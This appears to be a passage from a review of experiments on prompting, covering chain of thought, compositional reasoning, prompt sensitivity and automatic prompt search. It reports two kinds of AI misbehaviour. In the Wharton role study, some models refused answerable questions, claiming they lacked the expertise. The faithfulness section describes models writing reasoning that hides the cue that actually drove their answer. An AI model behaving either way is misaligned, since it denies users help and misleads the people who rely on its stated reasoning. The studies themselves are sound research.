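A model can combine statements correctly and still stop before selecting every correct option. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 solved a puzzle about cars that may not drive on certain days and wrote that three of the new options were true. The system prompt instructed it to select all the correct options, but it selected only one, because the original question was which statement was "definitely correct".

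In another example, the answer key is doubtful. The exam question asked which statement most effectively challenges an argument that smoking and drinking may not shorten life. The conversion treats the best answer, II, as the only true statement. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that III, which says that smoking and drinking are major causes of deadly cancers, also challenges the argument. Given that judgment, it was right to reject the option "not III and not IV". The paper presents this as a typical failure to combine steps, but the model's answer differs from the key because the model counted III as a challenge.

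Early stopping can't explain all the errors, since accuracy was only 31% when there was a single correct option. It fell to 12% when there were two or more.

The study doesn't show how much a better prompt would help. Liu and colleagues already asked for all the correct options and let models write up to 65,536 tokens. But they did not try requiring models to mark every option true or false before giving a final answer, which is the obvious remedy for early stopping.

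### Supplying the sub-questions

A prompt can also divide the task for the model. Meng and colleagues compared this with asking the model to think step by step. They mainly tested Gemma 3 27B and included the documents it needed in the prompt. They removed questions that could be answered without all the documents, and translated the rest from English into four languages.

When the question and documents were in the same language, the model answered both sub-questions correctly in 3% to 18% of the cases where it got the whole question wrong. These are shares of the wrong answers, so they aren't comparable with the compositionality gap defined above. When the documents were in other languages, the model got the first sub-question wrong in up to 33% of the cases where it got the whole question right. So the model doesn't always reach its answer through the steps a person would take.

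Asking the model to think step by step helped only a little on the questions it had failed despite getting both parts right. Meng and colleagues then used a prompt in three stages. For the Corliss Archer question, they asked the model who played her, put its answer into a second question about that person's government post, and finally showed it both questions and answers and asked the original question again. The average score on these failures rose from 7.2 to 39.8 out of 100. The dataset supplied the sub-questions, so a model that had to write its own might gain less.

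The remaining shortfall is hard to explain as a failure to combine the steps, because the answer to the second sub-question is also the answer to the whole question, so the model only has to repeat it at the last stage. Some of the shortfall may come from the score, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with the reference answer and so penalises correct answers in different words or another language.

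Maths problems are a better test because finding the final answer usually takes more than copying the last result. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, had GPT-5.4 divide each problem into steps, and gave other models different amounts of help. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once in eight attempts. The first column of results is for a Qwen3-8B that the researchers trained further on maths, and the second is for the standard Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off.

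| Help in the prompt | 354 varied problems | 38 competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 2 |
| General instruction to divide the problem | 96 | 5 |
| Steps from a different problem | 78 | 5 |
| Correct steps | 123 | 17 |
| Correct steps with their answers | 140 | 15 |

Giving the models a general instruction helped little or not at all, while giving them the correct steps helped considerably. This suggests that the models lacked a suitable plan and that telling them to make one was not enough. But the correct steps are part of the solution, so whoever writes the prompt must already know how to solve the problem or get another model to work it out.

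Most of the 354 problems remained unsolved even when the prompt included the intermediate steps and their answers. Each of the six models tested never solved 33% to 48% of the problems, even with this help, although it solved each of their intermediate steps separately at least once. This is a stricter version of the compositionality gap, because the model doesn't have to work out the intermediate results again. After removing cases that GPT-5.5 flagged as grading errors, the range was 24% to 37%.

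These shares are weak evidence about maths problems in general, because Wang and colleagues chose problems that an earlier version of Qwen3-8B could not solve as a whole, although it could solve the steps. They also never tested the last step, which turns the intermediate results into the final answer, because doing so would have given the answer away. A model may therefore fail because that step is too hard for it. Some of the plans left out a step.

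The researchers re-examined 18 problems on which they had judged a model's failure genuine. When they gave Qwen3-8B the steps and their answers, it solved 16 of the 18 at least once in eight attempts. Five of the 18 had faulty reference answers. In one clear example of what the researchers were looking for, Qwen3-8B solved both steps in all eight attempts but failed the whole problem all eight times, even with both answers in the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved the same problem in six of eight attempts with the same help.

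### Wrong answers and badly formatted ones

Combining tasks can also make a model fail to present its answer as instructed. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that take sound as input. Each recording contained two spoken questions, and the model had to answer, for example, only the one asked by a woman. The researchers compared its accuracy on this task with its accuracy when it answered both questions.

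They scored the answers both strictly, accepting only the required format, and leniently, using GPT-4o mini to find the answer the model intended. On maths questions chosen by the speaker's gender, MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored 26% under strict scoring and 93% under lenient scoring. It had scored 89% when answering both questions, so the apparent drop was entirely due to format. But in the other 39 of the 40 comparisons, accuracy fell even with lenient scoring, and the average drop was about 27 percentage points.

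With lenient scoring, a prompt that spelled out the steps (find the right speaker, recover the question, answer it) raised all four models' scores on factual questions, by 2 to 15 points. On maths questions, two models improved and two got worse, one of them by 11 points.

### Newer models

The gap between knowing facts and combining them has become small on the simplest questions. On 360 short questions about facts that several models reliably knew, Yu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B, an older model, failed 17%, while Qwen3-8B failed none, even with reasoning switched off. It still failed 21 of 100 questions in a more varied set that included science. Training on questions that combine facts also reduces such failures.

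Newer versions of a model did not consistently do better on the harder logic test. Liu, Weng and colleagues found that accuracy on the combined options rose from 17% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 30% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and from 30% for GLM-4.7 to 38% for GLM-5, but fell from 18% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 5% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Each model answered at most 60 of these questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The test also predates the current models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

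## Experiments on chain of thought and the framing of instructions

The simplest prompt for a task with several steps adds a few words asking the model to write the steps out. Writing them out lets the model do more computation than it can in a single pass. The benefit depends on the task, and it has shrunk since developers began training models to write steps without being asked.

### Tasks that benefit from written steps

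In 2024, asking models to write out their steps helped mostly with calculation and logic. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers between prompts that asked for steps and prompts that asked only for the answer. Asking for steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting a list of words), 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

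Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Writing out steps made little difference on commonsense questions and gave no overall gain on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts, like the one about Shirley Temple's government post.

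Sprague and colleagues also separated planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, from execution. Writing out steps mainly improved execution, although a model that passed its equations to a solver program did better still. This matters for misapplied rules because a model that can state the right rule mostly needs help carrying it out.

A prompt can also show the steps in worked examples. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether such examples teach a model a procedure it can apply to larger problems. They used an easy form of Blocks World in which every block starts on the table and the model must build one stack in a given order. The examples used stacks of two or three blocks, and the test problems used up to 20. The table shows accuracy on 261 problems.

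| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 4% | 19% | 10% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5% | 21% | 10% |
| Examples that explain why each move is legal | 7% | 15% | 5% |
| Examples of a method for any Blocks World problem | 51% | 37% | 37% |
| Examples of a method for this kind of stack only | 59% | 41% | 25% |

In Stechly and colleagues' tests, the general method, which takes every stack apart and then builds the new ones, did nearly as well as the narrowest prompt with the two GPT-4 models and better with Claude 3 Opus. These results don't support their conclusion that only the narrowest prompt kept most of the improvement. Their other finding, that accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew whichever prompt the model received, is better supported.

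Examples can also help without teaching the procedure they show. In another test, GPT-4 Turbo had to work out whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips. It got 56% right when it answered directly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Asking for steps without giving examples raised this to 96%, correct worked examples raised it to 99%, and examples with incorrect reasoning raised it to 97%. Most of the gain therefore came from having the model write out steps.

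In a third test, models had to simplify long bracketed expressions of one-digit sums. Five models got all 118 possible sums right when given them one at a time, but GPT-4 Turbo solved only about half of the long expressions, even with written steps. Stechly and colleagues inferred that accumulated small errors could not explain the failures, and that the model had failed to learn the procedure. This doesn't follow, because simplifying a long expression also requires finding the innermost bracket and copying the rest correctly, and the one-digit sums tested neither skill.

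These models are now old, and reasoning models such as GPT-5 have since carried out much longer procedures.

### Asking for steps from models that already write them

By mid-2025, asking models to think in steps helped much less than it had before. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each question 25 times with each prompt. In one prompt they told the model to think step by step, and in another they told it to answer directly, without explanation or thinking.

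Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average accuracy of models without built-in reasoning by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by only 4.4 for GPT-4o-mini, which could be chance. Among reasoning models, o3-mini gained 2.9 points, o4-mini gained 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. Answers also took 35% to 600% longer for the models without built-in reasoning and 20% to 80% longer for the reasoning models, which added 10 to 20 seconds per question for the latter.

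A higher average did not always make a model more dependable. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved on average, but the share of questions it got right in all 25 trials fell by 17.2 points. This can happen when reasoning steps introduce occasional mistakes on easy questions, because one mistake in 25 trials removes a question from that share but hardly changes the average.

Asking a reasoning model to write out its steps adds little because its training already makes it do so. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes this as a shift "from a prompting problem to a training problem". Meincke and colleagues found that many models without this training also wrote out some reasoning when the prompt contained only the question.

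Models often write out their steps even when told not to, which distorts measurements of the gains from chain of thought. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, they told the model to give only the final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the answer and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

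When 29 open models received the request, they wrote more than 16 tokens in 32% to 43% of their answers, depending on the test. Many of these longer answers contained working. On competition maths, the longer answers were right 38% of the time, compared with 18% for forced answers to the same questions and 47% for answers with a full chain of thought.

Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model tested, ran with its reasoning mode switched off. On competition maths, its accuracy was 2.7 points higher with a chain of thought than when it was asked for an answer, and 16.0 points higher than when it was forced to give one. The steps therefore helped, but asking for them added little because the model usually wrote some anyway. However, forcing an answer, by starting the model's reply and cutting it short, can itself change how the model answers.

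Meincke and colleagues' direct prompt was only a request for a direct answer, and models such as o3-mini reason before they answer regardless of the prompt. The small gains of the reasoning models are therefore a fair measure of what asking for chain of thought adds, but not of what reasoning adds.

Solved examples can have a hidden drawback for the same reason. Ariel and colleagues put five grade-school maths questions in the prompt, each followed by its answer alone. This appeared to lower accuracy by 5.7 points compared with requested answers, but raised it by 2.9 points compared with forced answers. The examples helped a little, but they also stopped most models from working the problem out, so the share of long answers fell from 44% to 4%.

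Models are also getting better at solving problems without written steps. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 has an even chance of immediately solving an easy maths problem that would take a person 3.5 minutes. This time had been doubling every nine months. If the trend continued, the best models at the end of 2026 would have the same chance on problems that take a person between eight and nine minutes. Greenblatt had also found that repeating the problem in the prompt, which gives the network more positions for computation, substantially improved immediate answers.

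### Steps that crowd out simple instructions

Asking a model to reason step by step can make it worse at following instructions that need no calculation. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words or mentioning AI three times. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of 13 models, and it lowered all 14 models' scores on ComplexBench, where the requirements depend on one another.

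The table shows some of the IFEval scores. For the last column, the prompt also told the model to review its reasoning and answer and correct them where necessary.

| Model | No request for steps | Steps | Steps and a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 84.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 88.3 |
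| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 92.1 |

For the two strongest models in the table, the harm is too small to be meaningful. Built-in reasoning also made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2 with its reasoning mode on. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3, compared with 85.2 for DeepSeek-V3.

Li, Yu and colleagues read the answers that changed when models reasoned step by step. The reasoning helped models produce valid JSON (a data format) and meet unusual requirements about words, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model focused on the content and exceeded a word limit, or added a helpful explanation to an answer meant to contain only a quotation. The models' attention to the words that stated the requirements also fell when they answered after a chain of thought. This drop fits the theoretical result that a prompt's effect can fade as the text after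 it grows, but it doesn't prove that the loss of attention caused the errors.

The review improved most models' IFEval scores, and several models scored higher with it than they had without steps. It was less useful on ComplexBench, where it lowered DeepSeek-V3's score from 71.1 to 65.2. The comparison doesn't show whether a review would work as well without the steps.

A later paper, *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), makes a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. According to the paper, reasoning shifts errors on IFEval from some types of requirement to others, which matches the mix of benefits and harms that Li, Yu and colleagues found.

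### Familiar problems with one condition changed

Long reasoning can also lead a model away from a condition it has read correctly. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered well-known problems so that the usual solution no longer worked. In one, Fibonacci's puzzle about how fast a pair of rabbits multiplies, they made the rabbits permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits stays the same. A reasoning model reinterpreted the infertility as temporary and produced the usual Fibonacci sequence. Another prompt included a statement that the problem was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, which the model treated as a typing error.

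On 80 altered puzzles, switching on reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 68% to 37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 73% to 53%. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 66%. The prompt included a request for steps whether reasoning was on or off, so the experiment compares ordinary written steps with the much longer chains of thought that reasoning models learn to write.

Jang and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the early part of each chain of thought took the altered condition into account. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B did this in 96% of runs, but only 38% of those runs ended with the right answer. Most failures therefore came after the model had considered the condition.

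Two remedies improved accuracy on altered competition maths problems. Cutting Qwen3-32B's reasoning short at 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy on the altered problems from 30% to 51%, but lowered its accuracy on the original ones from 73% to 29%. The other remedy was a note stating that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model must follow the instructions. The best of three versions of this note raised accuracy on the altered problems to 43% without lowering it on the originals.

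Jang and colleagues stress that the model still fell back on familiar solutions after reading the note. But it also scored 43% on these problems with its reasoning switched off, so the note recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to long reasoning. On a second set of maths problems, it recovered about 60% of the loss. These estimates are rough because one set had 34 problems and the other had 50.

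Jang and colleagues acknowledge that it is sometimes reasonable to suspect a typing error. People make mistakes in prompts, and a strange condition in a famous puzzle may well be one. A note that the condition is intended gives the model new information.

*Phantom Recall* (2025) found similar trouble in eleven other models, which rarely adjusted their reasoning when a familiar puzzle changed slightly. The advice to walk to the car wash may have a similar cause, since *BrainBench* points out that walking is the sensible choice in most questions about a nearby destination.

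### Errors placed in the chain

A model that checks its earlier steps should be able to recover from a mistake in them. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to grade-school maths problems and asked them to finish the solutions. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more from a friend and then gives away half of his buttons. GPT-4o-mini answered 28 when the partial solution had the correct sum, but when it contained the error 42 + 14 = 54, the model continued from 54 and answered 27.

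The table shows how an arithmetic error of this kind affected some of the models, each on 100 problems.

| Model | Correct beginning | Beginning with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

Large models mostly recovered from the arithmetic errors. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash recalculated the wrong figure and called it a typo. Across all 13 models, the arithmetic errors lowered scores by 18 points on average, compared with 3 for a false equation attributed to the problem's author, 2 for a missing step and less than 1 for irrelevant remarks. Changing the units lowered scores by 9 points, but some answers marked wrong may have been correct, because a question such as "How long will it take?" doesn't specify whether to answer in minutes or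 seconds.

Reasoning models can also recover from interference with their chains of thought. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) took problems that nine open models had all solved and altered each model's chain at one of five points. The changes included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model continued eight times from the altered chain. In most conditions, the models still solved nearly every problem in a majority of the continuations, although results were worse for smaller models and earlier changes.

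Recovering from irrelevant or misleading text could more than triple the length of the chain. Recovery also seemed to depend on expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased a chain without changing its content, these expressions became rarer and accuracy fell. Ordinary models are much worse than reasoning models at finding mistakes. GPT-4 located the first error in a series of arithmetic steps 44% of the time, while the reasoning model o3 did so 91% of the time.

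Reasoning models recover less easily from a longer bad start than from one bad step. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, mainly studied harmful requests. They made reasoning models continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning, and the models often kept reasoning in the same way. Flawed beginnings also led to more wrong answers in maths.

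A person who pastes a partial solution into a prompt should check the solution first, especially with a small model. With a large model, one error in the pasted text will probably do little harm.

### Whether a model uses the steps it writes

A chain of thought that applies a rule correctly must also be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, to count as evidence that the model used the rule. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which showed that models can take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then write reasoning that justifies it. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models don't always mention such influences either.

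Reasoning models seem to be more faithful than other models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful, but the study used only one kind of cue, a hint about which answer the user preferred.

Unfaithful chains also occur when nobody plants a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for them in answers to ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions, with different reasoning each time. For example, it might answer yes both when asked whether the Nile is longer than the Danube and when asked whether the Danube is longer than the Nile. Reasoning models did better here too, but were not entirely faithful.

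Another test is to insert errors into the chain of thought. If a mistake changes the answer, the answer depends on the chain. By this standard, the small models in *Fragile Thoughts* clearly used the steps they were given. An unchanged answer can be interpreted in two ways. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that models could reach the right answer even from a chain that contained mistakes, which suggests that the chain didn't matter, but von Recum and colleagues count much the same result as robustness.

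The text after the mistake can help tell these cases apart. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out a correction and continued from the corrected figure, so its written steps lead to its answer, unlike those in many of the multiplications that Dziri and colleagues studied.

Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argue in a 2025 post that chains of thought can be highly informative even when they are unfaithful (cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 2026). This is most plausible for long procedures, because a model that can't do a calculation in one pass has to rely on the intermediate results it writes down. On a short question, such as which of two decimals is larger, the model can reach an answer before it writes anything, so the written explanation is weaker evidence of what it did.

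### Rules that stop being true

Stating a rule in the prompt can make a model slower to respond when circumstances change. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, had four models play 80 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, choosing in each round whether to play against Sam or Alex. For the first 40 rounds, one opponent, say Sam, was the better choice because the model had a 70% chance of beating him. The opponents then swapped roles without warning. Only some of the prompts included a rule such as "Sam is not very good at this game".

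All four models were slow to adapt when they had the rule. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly adapted at all, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 adapted more readily. Extended reasoning had limited effects that varied by model. People also tend to keep following a rule they have been told after it stops working.

This failure differs from Gemma 2's in the button game, where the model worked out the right choice from its instructions and then made a different one. In rock-paper-scissors, the models relied on a statement in the prompt after the results had contradicted it. The statement about Sam was a factual claim, so a model could have revised it without disobeying anyone. The study compared giving the rule with withholding it. A natural next test would be to prompt the model to check the rule against the results.

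### Familiar and unfamiliar versions of a task

A familiar setting can mislead a model, as with the infertile rabbits, but it can also help. One popular test asks a model to join the last letters of several words. With worked examples, GPT-4 Turbo got 51% of these right in the experiments by Stechly and colleagues. It got 27% when asked to join the last vowels of the same kinds of words, and 26% when asked to take the first letter of the first word, the second letter of the second and so on. The new rules are as easy to state but somewhat harder to apply, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of the drop.

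*Semantic Deception* (2025) reports that reasoning models can fail even at addition when the content of the task is misleading. The models tested were o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have since replaced.

### Prohibitions and positive instructions

Prompt-writing guides often recommend telling a model what to do instead of what to avoid. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why prohibitions backfire, but only in one model with 7 billion parameters.

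Prohibitions can work well. *Don't Say It!* (2026) used the game Taboo, in which players describe a word without using certain related words. When three models weren't told which words were forbidden, they followed the rules in only 25% to 34% of their descriptions. Listing the forbidden words in the prompt substantially reduced violations, and turning on reasoning reduced them further for gpt-oss-20b.

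An instruction's exact wording can matter more than whether it is negative. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared different ways of asking for an exact count. One instruction with "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 points compared with a positive version, but another "avoid" instruction did about as well as the positive one. Moving the target to the end of the positive instruction lowered compliance by 18.2 points. Rewriting a prohibition as a positive instruction may therefore help little if the new sentence puts the target at the end.

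## Experiments that vary the prompt or search for the best one

If a model applied a rule reliably, its accuracy would not depend on irrelevant details, such as the prompt's layout or the numbers in it. Some researchers test this by changing only such details. Others vary the prompt to look for one that works better.

### Formatting and scoring

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues showed that superficial changes to a prompt's format can greatly change a model's accuracy. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) write in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* that the problem seems to occur in models of every family and size. They also cite later work that found large effects from changes as small as a different separator or letter case.

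Some of the variation comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to seven models in 12 templates, which differed in wording and in details such as whether the options had letters or numbers. They first scored the multiple-choice answers with a common automatic method that compares the probabilities a model gives to the options. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates. When the model wrote out its answer and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged it, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

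The models' ranking also became more stable. A rank correlation of 1 means two templates put the models in the same order. For four open models, the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on the science questions, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on the PhD-level questions of GPQA Diamond. On a maths test whose automatic scoring already recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation for all seven models was 0.96 with either method.

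Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of scoring than a flaw in the models. Their own check by human markers supports this for average scores, which stayed almost the same across templates, but not for single questions. The markers graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, under all 12 prompt templates. On 73% of the questions, the model was either right with every template or wrong with every template. On the other 27%, it was right with some templates and wrong with others, and this share was 48% on GPQA Diamond. Random sampling is unlikely to explain these changes, because the models always output their most probable token.

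### New numbers in old problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths questions, and wrote 50 new versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to 79%, while GPT-4o stayed at 95%. Changing the numbers had more effect than changing the names. The researchers suggested that some models' training data included the original questions, and that models imitate reasoning from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

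They also found it striking that a model's score varied between the 50 versions of the test. But any model that makes occasional mistakes will score differently on different sets of 100 questions. If Gemma 2 9B had a 79% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. The actual figure was lower, at 3.0, because the model nearly always gets some questions right and others wrong.

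Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov make this and other statistical objections in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. When they tested each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions of the questions, and one did significantly better. Two of these four results are doubtful because Mirzadeh and colleagues' table gives Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B the same scores and standard deviations on the new questions as their chat versions, which suggests a copying error.

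The new problems may also be harder. In one original question, a child has 62 toys, but the template for it allows only numbers between 100 and 500. Larger numbers lead to more arithmetic mistakes. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points, compared with its total drop of 5.9 points on the benchmark. Mirzadeh and colleagues agreed in a later version of their paper that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions, but said that extensive statistical testing would add little to the paper.

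Długosz and colleagues then reran the test on 20 of the open models. Eight showed a significant change, and Gemma 7B was not among them. The numbers in the new versions did tend to be larger, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. The researchers also tried four other prompt formats, two in ordinary language and two that asked for a Python program. In five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant with any of these formats. With only 100 original questions, the test could have missed a small effect, but there is little evidence of a general inability to handle new numbers.

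### Clauses that should change nothing

In a more convincing part of the same study, the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

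The table compares this with a change that makes the problems harder. In the basic version of one problem, the model must find the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. The harder version lowers the price again after 25 minutes and adds a discount on large bills.

| Model | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
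|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 63% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-mini | 95% | 89% | 66% |
| o1-preview | 93% | 94% | 77% |

Adding one irrelevant clause hurt performance more than adding two clauses that required extra work. In the examples that Mirzadeh and colleagues print, the models do the arithmetic correctly but make mistakes about what to include, so this is mostly a recognition failure.

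Putting eight solved versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, in the prompt helped several weaker models considerably but made little difference to some others. The researchers took this as a sign of a deeper problem that prompting cannot easily fix. They did not try telling the models that some information might be irrelevant, an obvious test that Ivanova and colleagues later proposed.

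*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original problems with irrelevant clauses had never been released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. Accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether a reasonable person might include each clause in the calculation. It judged the clause truly irrelevant in only 117 questions, and on these each model's accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which could be chance.

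The choice of questions explains this, rather than progress in the models, because GPT-4o was in the original study too and also lost almost nothing on the filtered questions. Many of the clauses were ambiguous. For example, someone who mentions that five kiwis were small might well want to leave them out.

However, the filter may have been too strict and removed some of the clauses that really do mislead models. For example, it removed a clause about what an item cost last month, which a careful reader would ignore when asked about today's price. In the original study, a similar clause misled o1-preview, which took 10% off a shopping bill because prices had been lower the year before. When a second model checked the clauses, it kept 36% of them instead of 12%, and the drop was still not significant. Current models can evidently ignore a plainly irrelevant clause, but how they handle less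 obvious ones is uncertain.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Changing the numbers had a much larger effect on results for the puzzle about Alice's brother, who has one more sister than she does. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) wrote four versions of the puzzle with different small numbers and gave each version to every model at least 30 times.

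GPT-4 was right 48% of the time on average, but it was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. This held for a plain prompt, a prompt that asked the model to think carefully and one that asked for only the answer. The accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also varied greatly from version to version. Taking a vote among several answers would not help, because a model usually gave the same wrong answer each time on the versions it did badly on.

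When the question was how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer, the models did well on all four versions. They could therefore count Alice as a girl and add her to her sisters, but they often failed to recognize that her brother's sisters are the same group of girls.

Training on a puzzle can hide this weakness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the puzzle became public, and solved it nearly every time. It did much worse on a new version with both Alice and a brother called Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues reproduced the pattern by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the original puzzle.

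Reasoning models did better, but the accuracy of many still varied between versions of the puzzle. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 got 59% right, although it scored 80% on a high-school maths competition. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 73% on the competition and 0.3% on the puzzle. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview got more than 70% right and varied little. The study includes no models from 2026. It also uses only a few numbers for each puzzle, so it cannot show what makes one version harder than another.

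There is more opinion than measurement on how sensitive current models in general are to their prompts. The survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) lists prompt sensitivity among the problems that have persisted through every generation of GPT models, but does not measure it. The evidence from 2026 models in earlier sections, on exact word counts and the car-wash question, suggests that wording and surrounding text still matter for some tasks.

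### Popular advice

People who write prompts often offer the model a tip, threaten it or tell it that it is an expert. Meincke, Mollick and their colleagues at the Wharton School, who also ran the test of step-by-step prompting, have tried several of these methods. According to the summary in Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*, threats and tips did not significantly improve accuracy on difficult tests. They changed the results on individual questions, sometimes dramatically, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict which prompt would help with which question.

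In the study of expert roles, the group gave six models about 500 hard questions in science, engineering and law. Knowledge at Wharton reports that telling a model it was an expert did not consistently improve its accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. Telling the models to answer as a toddler lowered accuracy for four of the six. Models given a role in the wrong field sometimes refused to answer on the grounds that they lacked the expertise, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts.

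Guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourages users to assign roles, according to the same article. A role can still usefully change the tone and presentation of an answer, but for accuracy the Wharton group recommends instructions specific to the task.

Chance variation between trials helps explain why so many people believe in such methods. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. If someone tries it once with a tip and once without, the two results will differ half the time even if the tip does nothing. Even with 25 attempts per prompt, about 7 in 200 questions like this would show a difference of more than 30 points by chance. Anyone who looks only at the most striking examples will therefore find apparent successes for any prompt. The problem also affects researchers. Długosz and colleagues cite a 2024 re-evaluation of several advanced prompting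 techniques, which mostly found no significant difference from a simple prompt.

### How an automatic search works

Language models can write many versions of a prompt but cannot tell which will work best, according to *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025). Prompt optimization therefore tests each version on examples with known answers. A well-known method is GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe. It works as follows:

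1. Run the current prompt on three training examples. Record what the model wrote, its score and a comment on what went wrong, such as which documents it failed to find.
2. Show this record to a language model and ask it to write a better prompt.
3. Run the new prompt on the same three examples. If it scores higher than the old one, add it to the pool and test it on a larger set of validation examples.
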